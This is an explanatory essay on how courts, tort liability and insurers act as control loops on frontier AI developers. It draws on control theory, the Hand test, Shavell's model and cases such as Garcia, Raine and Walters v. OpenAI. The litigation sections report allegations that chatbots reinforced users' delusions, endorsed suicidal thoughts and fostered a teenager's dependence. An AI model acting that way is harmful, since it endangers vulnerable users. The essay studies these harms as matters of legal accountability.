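# Courts, tort liability and insurers as controls on frontier AI developers

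## How courts and insurers act as control loops on AI developers

Courts and insurers are among the outside parties that influence how companies build artificial intelligence. When an AI model causes harm, the injured person can sue the company behind it, and a court can order that company to pay. An insurer can agree in advance to cover part of that payment in return for a premium, on conditions it sets. The most relevant companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the lawsuits are in the United States, so American law matters most.

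Outside pressure matters because the safety of an AI system depends on the company's people and incentives as well as its software. Kroll, Smart and colleagues draw this lesson in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) from older disasters such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after business pressure had led Boeing to suppress safety work. A regulator is the obvious body to apply outside pressure. Where there is no regulator and no other way to make managers care about safety, the public tends to turn to the legal system, as the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson observes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The United States was roughly in that position on frontier AI in 2024. That year, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung proposed lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrived and a supplement to it afterwards, though they said they would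 probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

### Terms from law and insurance

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. University of Iowa Pressbooks' *Introduction to Tort Law* divides torts into intentional, negligent and strict liability torts, and the last two matter most for AI developers. Judges have made most of this law case by case, and each of the fifty states has its own version.

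Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A developer owes that care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its products. If it ignored a safety statute or common industry practice, courts treat that as strong evidence against it.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The classic case is an abnormally dangerous activity, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

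Product liability is a manufacturer's or seller's liability for injury caused by its product. According to *Introduction to Tort Law*, a Congressional Research Service primer, the plaintiff generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The plaintiff need not prove carelessness, although in practice many states mix strict and negligence-like tests. Whether an AI model counts as a "product" is contested. In 2024, the most common view was that software did not count unless it came inside a physical object. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) reports that strict liability made recovery much easier from the 1960s, but that many states began limiting it again in the 1980s.

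A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make good the loss, and sometimes punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish and deter. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages must be reasonable and proportionate to the harm, according to Justia's account of the case. Most viable claims end earlier in a settlement, where the plaintiff agrees to drop the case, usually for money, and the court does not decide who was right.

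The premium is the price of an insurance policy, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under it. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from coverage. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

### Terms from control theory

Engineers use the phrase control loop for any arrangement in which a controller observes a process, compares what it observes with a goal, acts on the process and then observes again. Åström and Murray (2006), in a draft of their textbook on feedback, reduce it to sensing, computation and actuation. A room thermostat has all the parts. The thermometer is the sensor, the furnace is the actuator (the part that acts on the process), and the room is the controlled process. The controller compares the chosen temperature *r* with the measured temperature *y* and acts on the error, *e*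 = *r* − *y*. In the common scheme called proportional control, the strength of the response is

*u* = *ke*

where the gain *k* determines how hard the controller pushes for an error of a given size. The formula holds only up to the most the actuator can deliver. Past that point a larger error brings no larger response.

The controller also needs a model of the process that represents its current state and how an action will change it. A thermostat's model is a couple of numbers and a rule. The head of an oil company needs a far broader model, though it can be much less detailed about any single refinery. Courts and insurers only partly meet each of the four conditions for control listed in *Engineering a Safer World*: a goal, the power to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state.

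Feedback responds to an observed result. Its weakness is that it cannot act until an error has occurred. Feedforward acts on a prediction, before the result occurs. For example, a chemical plant can measure a disturbance coming from an upstream unit and adjust before it arrives. Feedforward needs a good model, because a poor one leads to corrections that are the wrong size or come at the wrong time. Courts mostly supply feedback. A developer that adds a safeguard because it expects a lawsuit is using feedforward, since it acts on its own guess about what a court would do rather than on an actual judgment.

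Delay is the time from a harm until the court's or insurer's response changes the developer's conduct. It builds up at every stage because the sensor reports late, the actuator responds slowly to the command, and the process responds slowly to the actuator.

A slow controller can still be useful if it sets the target for a fast one. In a laboratory water bath, for example, one controller can hold the heater at a target temperature and correct it quickly, while a second measures the temperature of the water far from the heater, which warms slowly, and occasionally adjusts that target. The second controller only has to get the target right, because the first handles fast disturbances. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control*, from a process control course, gives the rule of thumb that the inner (fast) loop should be at least three times as fast as the outer (slow) one, since otherwise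 the pair can become unstable.

Courts and insurers are outer loops of this kind. The inner loop is the developer's own safety process of testing before release, monitoring afterwards and fixing what goes wrong. This process works much faster than a lawsuit, so the slowness of courts does not rule them out as controllers. Their slowness becomes a serious defect if the developer's process does not really follow the target that the outer loop sets, or if a single accident can do unacceptable damage before the outer loop first responds. Engineers usually handle a long delay by leaving more control to the inner loop, which gets its information sooner, but here that would mean relying more on the developer, whose judgment the outer loop is meant to check.

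### The court loop

In outline the court loop runs: harm, complaint, discovery, judgment or settlement, changed conduct.

A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues shows the stages of the control loop. A company releases a powerful model without carefully testing how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The damage is the signal, but a court learns of it only when a victim files a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. To file one, the victim has to know that an AI model was involved and which company released it.

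If the judge lets the case proceed, each side must hand over documents and testimony in discovery. This is the most sensitive part of the control loop because it picks up test results and internal messages that outsiders would otherwise never see. It is also the court's main chance to build what engineers call a process model, an account of how the system being controlled works.

The court then considers the evidence and arguments and asks whether the company took reasonable care and whether the misuse was foreseeable. If the misuse was not foreseeable, the criminal's act may count as an intervening cause, which ends the company's liability. Developers will find that argument harder to make than most manufacturers would, since many developers have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. Even so, some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for obviously foreseeable misuse,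 and states may divide over AI in the same way.

A court acts on a developer through its judgment, which is usually an order to pay money and occasionally an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A settlement also influences the developer because it costs money, but it produces no ruling. In the last stage of the loop, the company's managers decide whether the next model gets better tests. A published judgment also affects companies that had no part in the case, because they can learn from it what a court is likely to require of them.

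### The insurer loop

The insurer loop is shorter and starts again at each renewal. The insurer assesses risk and claims, then sets a premium and conditions, and the developer changes its conduct in response. Before selling a policy, the insurer's underwriters examine the applicant and estimate how much the policy will cost the insurer. Once the policy is running, the insurer revises that estimate using claims from this customer and others like it. It can influence the developer through the premium, the policy limit, the exclusions and any conditions it attaches, such as a requirement to test a model before release. It can also refuse to insure the developer.

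Unlike a court, an insurer can act on a developer that has not yet harmed anyone. For that developer, the premium is a feedforward control, set by predicting losses. The prediction relies on feedback from other people's losses, but a new technology may have produced few of them. Feedforward control with a poor model of the process makes corrections that are too large or too small, and a premium based on little data has the same fault.

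The two loops also affect each other. Liability insurance pays what a developer owes to people it has injured, so an insurer's claims depend heavily on court awards and settlements. If victims rarely sue, the insurer receives few claims and has little reason to charge a careless developer more. Insurance in turn weakens the effect of court judgments, because a developer with good cover pays less of a judgment itself (insurers call the resulting drop in care moral hazard).

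### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to inadequate control, whereas older methods look for a chain of broken parts. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing enforced a safety constraint, a limit that the system's behaviour must respect. This can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, software on the Mars Polar Lander took sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed and shut down its engines during descent. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of the usual probability and severity. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when safety requires it, gives a wrong one, gives it too early or too late, or stops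 it too soon or continues it too long.

Other researchers have already applied the method to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to trace how people could lose control of systems that contain AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies it to welfare software in a Dutch city, following control and feedback up through the organisation to the institutions above it. One hazard it identifies is that citizens could be unable to contest a wrong decision, which is a missing feedback path. The four failures apply to courts and insurers too, as these illustrations show.

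| Unsafe control action | Court | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A thief uses an AI model to steal a bank login. The victim never learns that AI was involved, so she does not sue the developer. | The insurer never asks about safeguards and charges careful and careless developers the same premium. |
| Wrongly given | A judgment relies so heavily on one company's frank risk memo that other companies stop writing such memos. | A discount rewards a certificate that has little to do with how the model behaves. |
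| Given at the wrong time | The judgment arrives after the developer has withdrawn the model. | The premium goes up at renewal, months after a risky release. |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | An injunction expires before the developer has fixed the fault. | An exclusion written for an early, unreliable model stays in the policy for years, so the insurer has no reason to check the safer models that follow. |

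The failure in the first row is probably the commonest for courts, since a court does nothing until somebody asks it to.

A correct action can also fail because nobody follows it. Leveson and Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for the hazard analysis built on STAMP, warn that a diagram of who controls whom "does not assume obedience". This matters a great deal for damages because they only require a developer to pay, unlike an injunction, which orders it to act or stop acting in a certain way. A rich company can pay damages and carry on as before.

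### Where the analogy strains

Unlike a thermostat, which has a target temperature, a court has no target level of AI safety. Compensatory damages do have something like a set point, the plaintiff's position before the injury, and the court has done its job once the money restores that position. Safer models are a side effect, though one that people seriously hope for. The Congressional Research Service reports that consumer advocates defend strong product liability both as compensation and as an incentive to make safe products. Insurers have a commercial target, so a dangerous developer can be a good customer if it pays a high enough premium.

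Litigation is too selective to be a good sensor. A court acts only when someone sues, which requires an identifiable victim with a legally recognised loss and the money or the lawyer to pursue it. AI-driven interference in an election may harm millions of people without giving any one of them a good claim. Harms spread thinly over many victims or several jurisdictions are also hard to bring to court.

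Courts are also limited to the facts of the case before them. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, data from earlier launches had already shown erosion of the seals that later failed. Those data were the most valuable to a safety engineer because nobody had died yet, but for the same reason they gave no one grounds to sue for damages. When someone does sue, the court decides who must pay whom. Leveson thinks an accident investigation should explain why the controls failed, and that looking for someone to punish distracts from this. Discovery may reveal the explanation, but the judge has no duty to look for it beyond what the claim requires.

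Finally, a frontier developer sells in every state, and the courts of fifty states can set different standards of care for the same model. In control terms, several controllers are acting on one process without coordination, which the *STPA Handbook* lists among the flaws to look for in a design. Van der Merwe and colleagues see an advantage in having many courts, because an industry finds it harder to capture them than to capture one agency. But companies have long lobbied legislatures to limit tort claims, and a successful campaign lowers the gain of the control loop.

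## How the prospect of damages sets the level of care

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to prevent it. Law-and-economics scholars have used an economic model with only a few variables to work out how strong that reason is under different liability rules. The answer depends largely on how often injured people are compensated, which nobody yet knows for AI.

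### The Learned Hand test

In 1947 a federal appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

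*B* < *PL*

Few precautions eliminate a risk, so economists read *P* as the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. Suppose that spending $20 million on extra testing and safeguards before a release would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 5% to 2%. Expected harm would fall by $30 million, from $50 million to $20 million. That is more than the precaution costs, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

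Judges usually tell jurors only to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Hand's formula is one account of what "reasonable" could mean, but few courts do the calculation.

### Care and activity under the two standards

The economist Steven Shavell compared negligence with strict liability in 1980. Let *x* be what the developer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of harm, which falls as *x* rises, and *H* the harm. The total cost to society is

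*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

The efficient level of care, *x*\*, minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. Applying the Hand test to each extra dollar of care gives the same level, because each dollar spent up to that point reduces expected harm by more than a dollar, and each dollar beyond it by less.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for all the harm. It therefore chooses *x*\*, the level of care that minimizes the sum of the two costs, and the court does not have to work out what that level is.

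Under negligence, the court does have to work out the right level of care. Suppose it correctly requires *x*\*. A developer that spends *x*\* owes no damages. One that spends less is also liable for damages, so its expected total cost is at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*H*, which is more than *x*\*. Spending more than *x*\* gives no extra protection from lawsuits, so the developer again chooses *x*\*.

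The two rules differ in whether the developer pays for the harm that remains after it has taken proper care, which is $20 million in the example. Suppose the release would earn $30 million before safety costs. Under negligence, a careful developer spends $20 million on the precaution and releases the model for a $10 million profit. But the release also imposes $20 million of expected harm on other people, so overall it produces a net loss of $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm too, so it would not release the model.

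Shavell's general result is that only strict liability restrains both how carefully people do a risky activity and how much of it they do. For a frontier developer, the activity is releasing models and selling their use. A judge in a negligence case could in principle rule that no reasonable company would have released the model, but that would mean weighing the whole value of the release against its risks, and courts seldom attempt anything so broad. The result applies most clearly to harm to strangers, because customers who understood a risk to themselves would pay less for the product, which would restrain sales even without a lawsuit.

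### When some harms go unpaid

So far the model assumes that every harm leads to payment. If the chance of payment is instead *q*, a strictly liable developer expects to pay *qp*(*x*)*H*, and the precaution that prevents $30 million of harm saves the developer only *q* times $30 million. When *q* is one half, the precaution saves $15 million, which is less than its $20 million cost, so the developer skips it. The precaution pays for itself only if *q* is at least two thirds.

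The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by 1/*q*. If only half of all harms lead to payment, each payment should be double the loss. The developer then expects to pay *q* × (1/*q*) × *p*(*x*)*H* = *p*(*x*)*H*, which restores the full incentive. In the control loop, the multiplier offsets the loss of gain from a low *q*.

A low *q* seems to weaken the incentive for care less under negligence, because a careful developer escapes liability completely. This advantage disappears if courts hold a careless developer liable only for the harm that the missing precaution would have prevented, as the rules on causation in principle require.

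| Rule | Expected cost with the precaution | Expected cost without it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every harm paid for | $40 million | $50 million | Take it |
| Strict liability, half of harms paid for | $30 million | $25 million | Skip it |
| Strict liability, half paid for, damages doubled | $40 million | $50 million | Take it |
| Negligence, half paid for | $20 million | $25 million | Take it |
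| Negligence, half paid for, only preventable harm counts | $20 million | $15 million | Skip it |

American courts do not set damages by this formula. Punitive damages come closest to a multiplier, but *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) lists obstacles to using them that way. Plaintiffs generally have to prove malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are many times the compensatory damages. (Weil has his own plan for punitive damages, aimed at catastrophes too large for any developer to pay for.) It would also be hard to estimate *q*, because courts see only the cases that reach them and *q* varies with the type of harm. It may be fairly high for a death where the family has the chat logs and close to zero for a stolen bank password, so the two would need very different multipliers.

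To be paid, a victim has to connect the injury to a particular developer and sue, then establish duty, breach and causation, then defeat defences based on Section 230 and the First Amendment, and then collect the money. If the victim had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of these seven steps, independently of the others, *q* would be about 48%. So the one half in the example is not especially pessimistic.

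For some harms *q* is zero whatever the court thinks of the developer. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) describes a company that publishes details of its model and training. Its rivals catch up, and the leading company responds by hurrying and taking less care. If someone is hurt as a result, no court would hold the company that published the details liable. A victim who wins a case may also be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the case was decided.

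### Duty, breach and causation

Duty is easiest to establish when the injured person was using the product, and harder when a user attacks a stranger. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT would have alerted any reasonable person, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She alleges that OpenAI either ignored the signs or never built the means to recognise them. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the same shooting. It argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans, and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

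The first of those grounds would be harder to argue in a group of cases from British Columbia, in which families allege that OpenAI's own employees had warned, months before a school shooting, that the user posed a real threat. If the families can prove this, the harm was plainly foreseeable. This gives companies a reason not to monitor their users closely, because those that do will know more and have more to answer for. The Florida claim would encourage monitoring, because it treats the lack of it as a fault in itself. Unless courts accept claims like the Florida one, companies will be safer from liability if they don't know what their users are doing.

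Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a pliable concept, and point out that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair. Because judges have this much discretion, it is hard for a developer's lawyers to estimate *q* in advance.

Whether a developer breached its duty of care depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. In an older industry, a court can look at what other companies do, but frontier AI has only a handful of companies, and their methods change with every generation of models. This problem predates AI. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball says that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because a developer's standard of care is hard to define.

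An early ruling on breach favoured the developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, deciding the case without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work on reducing errors showed it had not been negligent. The second reason is consistent with the Hand model, which rewards spending that lowers risk. The first is more troubling because a disclaimer costs almost nothing and doesn't make ChatGPT any more accurate. It should count only to the extent that it stops people from believing false statements.

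Other courts may be harder to satisfy. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss a similar claim against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck. That ruling only allows Starbuck's claim to continue, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's win, which came after the court had looked at evidence.

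Damages also depend on causation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide blame his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's defence, quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, is that the model repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm and told him more than 100 times to contact people he trusted or a crisis line. A jury could take this as evidence that ChatGPT did not cause the death, but it could equally ask why the conversation was still going after a hundred such warnings.

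### *Garcia* and the question of what a product is

Plaintiffs would often rather sue over a defective product than over careless conduct. The best-known ruling on whether they can do so with a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, and Google, where the underlying technology began, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son Sewell. He had allegedly become addicted to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*.

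In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead when she ruled on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim. She dealt briefly with the question of duty, reasoning that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk.

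She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction between design and content "completely nonsensical". He argues that an app's design is itself a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the chatbot does. He has a point about chatbots that insist they are real people, since that design choice consists entirely of words, but a missing button for reporting problems is much easier to separate from the content. Goldman also argues that the lack of age checks can never be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the US Supreme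 Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages.

The part of the order about Google may matter most to frontier developers. Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, based on allegations that it had built the original model, helped integrate it into the app and supplied cloud computing. Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its language model could then be strictly liable for whatever they build. Frontier developers sell a great deal of access to their models for this purpose. Such liability would give them a reason to check what customers do with a model, and to refuse small customers who bring in too little revenue to justify the checking.

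Conway also allowed a claim to proceed that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the model, after employees warned that users might read too much into its words. Goldman notes that evidence of later fixes might have defeated the claim, but a judge could not consider such evidence at this stage.

Commentators disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reads it as holding that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of these claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for the defence side, says the question remained open. The first reading is closer to the words of the order. But a trial judge's order does not bind other courts. No higher court has reviewed Judge Conway's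 reasoning, because she refused to let the companies appeal early and the parties later settled.

Courts in earlier social media cases took different approaches to whether a platform is a product. A California state judge held in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) that Facebook was more like a service than a product. Later that year, a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and assessed each disputed feature separately, much as Conway did afterwards. The *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) reports that the judge in California's coordinated state cases dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim continue. A plaintiff who fails to show that a platform is a product may therefore still have a negligence claim.

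The next big test is in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. The proceedings are titled the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. Google argued similarly in a separate suicide case in May 2026, saying that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability. On 1 December 2026 the San Francisco families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A federal judge has also let a case against OpenAI over a murder and suicide proceed, but the judge decided only whether the case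 had to wait for a parallel state case, according to Courthouse News.

Persuading courts that chatbots are products would help plaintiffs less than the phrase "strict product liability" suggests. Most complaints about chatbots concern design, and since 1998 the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for judges, has recommended judging designs by weighing their risks against their usefulness. This approach is close to the Hand test, and it usually requires a plaintiff to point to a safer design that the company could feasibly have used.

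AI developers have an unusual defense because it may be hard to name the design choice that caused a model's harmful reply. As Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025, nobody programs a generative model to produce a particular sentence, and its makers cannot say exactly why it did. This defense works better for the model than for the app around it, because people deliberately decide whether the app checks ages, flags alarming conversations or ends them.

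### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher of information supplied by someone else. Social media companies have used it to defeat many lawsuits. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner explains in *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* that it suits AI developers less well because the model writes the disputed text. Reason quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, as saying that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal.

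Two rulings of March 2026 show where the limit of the Section 230 defence may lie. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped to write the advertisements, and the court rejected the defence. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements, and the court accepted it. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost because the court later held that federal securities law overrode their claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

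In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is only a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. Mike Masnick criticises the decision in Techdirt's *section 230* (2026), arguing that the law's main value was in getting bad cases dismissed at the earliest moment. If he is right about the effect, more companies will have to go through discovery before they can win, which raises what a developer expects to spend on a lawsuit even if *q* stays the same. But legal fees are a poor substitute for damages, since a careful developer may have to pay them too.

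The First Amendment may be a stronger defence, because legislatures cannot repeal it. The companies in *Garcia* argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway accepted that the companies could rely on their users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

Critics immediately attacked that part of the order. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the result unfortunate. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called the judge's analysis cursory. Goldman thinks she was flatly wrong because stringing words together is what speech means. He also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois ruling that used the First Amendment to reject claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users.

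The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech in the ordinary sense, but that alone does not rule out lawsuits over it. Courts award damages for defamation, which consists entirely of speech, within limits set by the First Amendment. If an appeals court eventually rejects Conway's view, the ruling would probably block some claims about what chatbots say and leave claims about features such as age checks largely intact.

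The Regional Court of Munich in Germany held that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *liability* (2026) reports that the court therefore treated Google as directly responsible for the false claims and ordered it to stop spreading them.

### The dispute over strict liability

Strict liability would let courts avoid the question of breach, on which little is settled. Weil argues that it should be the main tool for governing frontier AI, because developers and their customers receive most of the benefit of more capable models while other people bear most of the risk. He says the standard economic response is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. He prefers liability to a tax because nobody can say in advance how much risk a particular decision by an AI company adds. A tax works for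 carbon dioxide because each ton does roughly the same damage.

Weil also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they need not decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. He adds that it gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence only requires them to use established ones. This second argument is strong because, as Weil says, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. He accepts that liability alone is not enough, because a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with any rival that copies it.

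The existing legal route would be the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues set out what courts consider:

- how large the risk is
- how far reasonable care can reduce it
- how valuable the activity is to society
- how common the activity is

Frontier AI fits some of these criteria well, since only a few companies develop it and the risks could be very large. Its social value counts against strict liability. Courts also usually do not apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or otherwise given up control. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download could benefit from that limit, but one that runs the model on its own servers would find it harder to claim to have given up control. Weil would have legislatures set the rule in advance rather than wait for judges to resolve such points.

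The usual objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Weil replies that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. This is true if the developer collects all the benefits, but often it will not. Suppose a release earns $30 million, needs a $20 million precaution and leaves $20 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would lose $10 million, so it would cancel the release. But if the release also gave the public $15 million of benefits that the developer could not charge for, it would be worth $5 million overall. Weil would pay for such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, which he thinks would be better targeted than excusing developers from liability for the harm they cause. That works in principle, but the subsidy has to exist and reach the right projects.

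Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects to strict liability for AI-caused harms because of its insurance costs. In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which Robinette reproduces, he responds to the common view that AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, so only strict liability will make companies pay. Geistfeld argues that many victims already have health insurance or another policy that covers the injury. If the company's liability insurance has to cover it too, the public pays twice, through its own premiums and through higher prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this overlap, and would leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety.

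In the running example, a switch to strict liability would be worth $10 million if it persuaded the developer to take the precaution. If it also added more than $10 million to the cost of insurance, it would not be worth making. The objection therefore depends on the benefit of the extra care and the added cost of insurance, neither of which anyone has measured for frontier AI. It is strongest for ordinary injuries, where most victims are insured and better care would prevent few accidents. It is weaker where health insurers can reclaim their costs from the damages, and weaker still for severe risks that extra care could substantially reduce.

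Ball is skeptical of tort law in general. He argues that American innovation has tended to flourish where liability was limited, and that judges built the modern system of product liability with little input from voters. He also compares tort cases to a casino, because a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums. A developer facing such unpredictable awards learns little about how much care to take. Ball would prefer companies and their business customers to divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms for each use. In return, the developers would be shielded from tort claims.

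One reader of Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional objected in a comment that the person who gets hurt may have no contract with anyone. Ball had suggested that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the two companies drafting a contract would both save money by setting that compensation low. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, so they would face much the same question as a court about the right level of damages.

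Ball also says that his contracts would not suit catastrophic risks, and that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them. The losses are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. Shavell's model does not account for this, since it assumes that the developer multiplies even a very small probability by a very large harm and acts on the result. Weil would address the problem by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an underwriter has to consider the risk even if the managers would rather not.

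## How long a lawsuit takes, compared with how fast models change

Shavell's model treats damages as if the developer paid them on the day of the harm. In practice the developer pays years later, if at all, and by then it is usually selling a different AI model. Outsiders can seldom tell when a lawsuit changed a developer's conduct, but they can date the harm, the complaint, the first important ruling, and the settlement or verdict.

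### From harm to complaint

Families who blame a chatbot for a death have so far sued within months. Megan Garcia's son died in February 2024 and she sued in October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The next three examples come from a list of cases published by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson PC (2026). Adam Raine died in April 2025 and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Jonathan Gavalas died in October 2025 and his father sued Google the following March. After the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, plaintiffs filed seven complaints in a federal court in San Francisco within eleven weeks.

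Experience probably helps lawyers file sooner. Lawyers who prepared the Raine complaint say they based it largely on their work for Garcia. But some delays will stay long for reasons lawyers can't control. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his family sued in October. They had waited three months for news from the police examining his devices, and only later found American lawyers, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

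All of these cases involve a death or a shooting, so they say little about harms that victims are slow to notice.

The developer may have the information much sooner than a court. OpenAI employees allegedly warned about the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, eight months before the attack. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had this information internally about ten months before any court did.

### From complaint to verdict

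Most of the time passes after the complaint is filed. In *Garcia*, the court let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, seven months after the complaint. In January 2026, 22 months after the death, the parties agreed to settle, so no jury heard the case.

*Raine* has already taken most of that time without a verdict. It is now one of 33 lawsuits against OpenAI that San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is handling together. On 1 December 2026 the lawyers were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

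A company can spend months arguing about which court should go first, as OpenAI did in the Soelberg litigation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His mother's estate sued in a California state court in December, and his own estate sued in federal court on 29 December. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second case or make it wait for the first. He refused on 13 April 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. His ruling came eight months after the deaths and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. In Florida, OpenAI was still asking a judge to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting about 17 months after it happened, according to Law360.

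No chatbot death case has yet reached a verdict, so the best guide to how long one might take is a car case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Her family sued in 2021. In August 2025, six years and three months after the crash, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, which postpones payment further.

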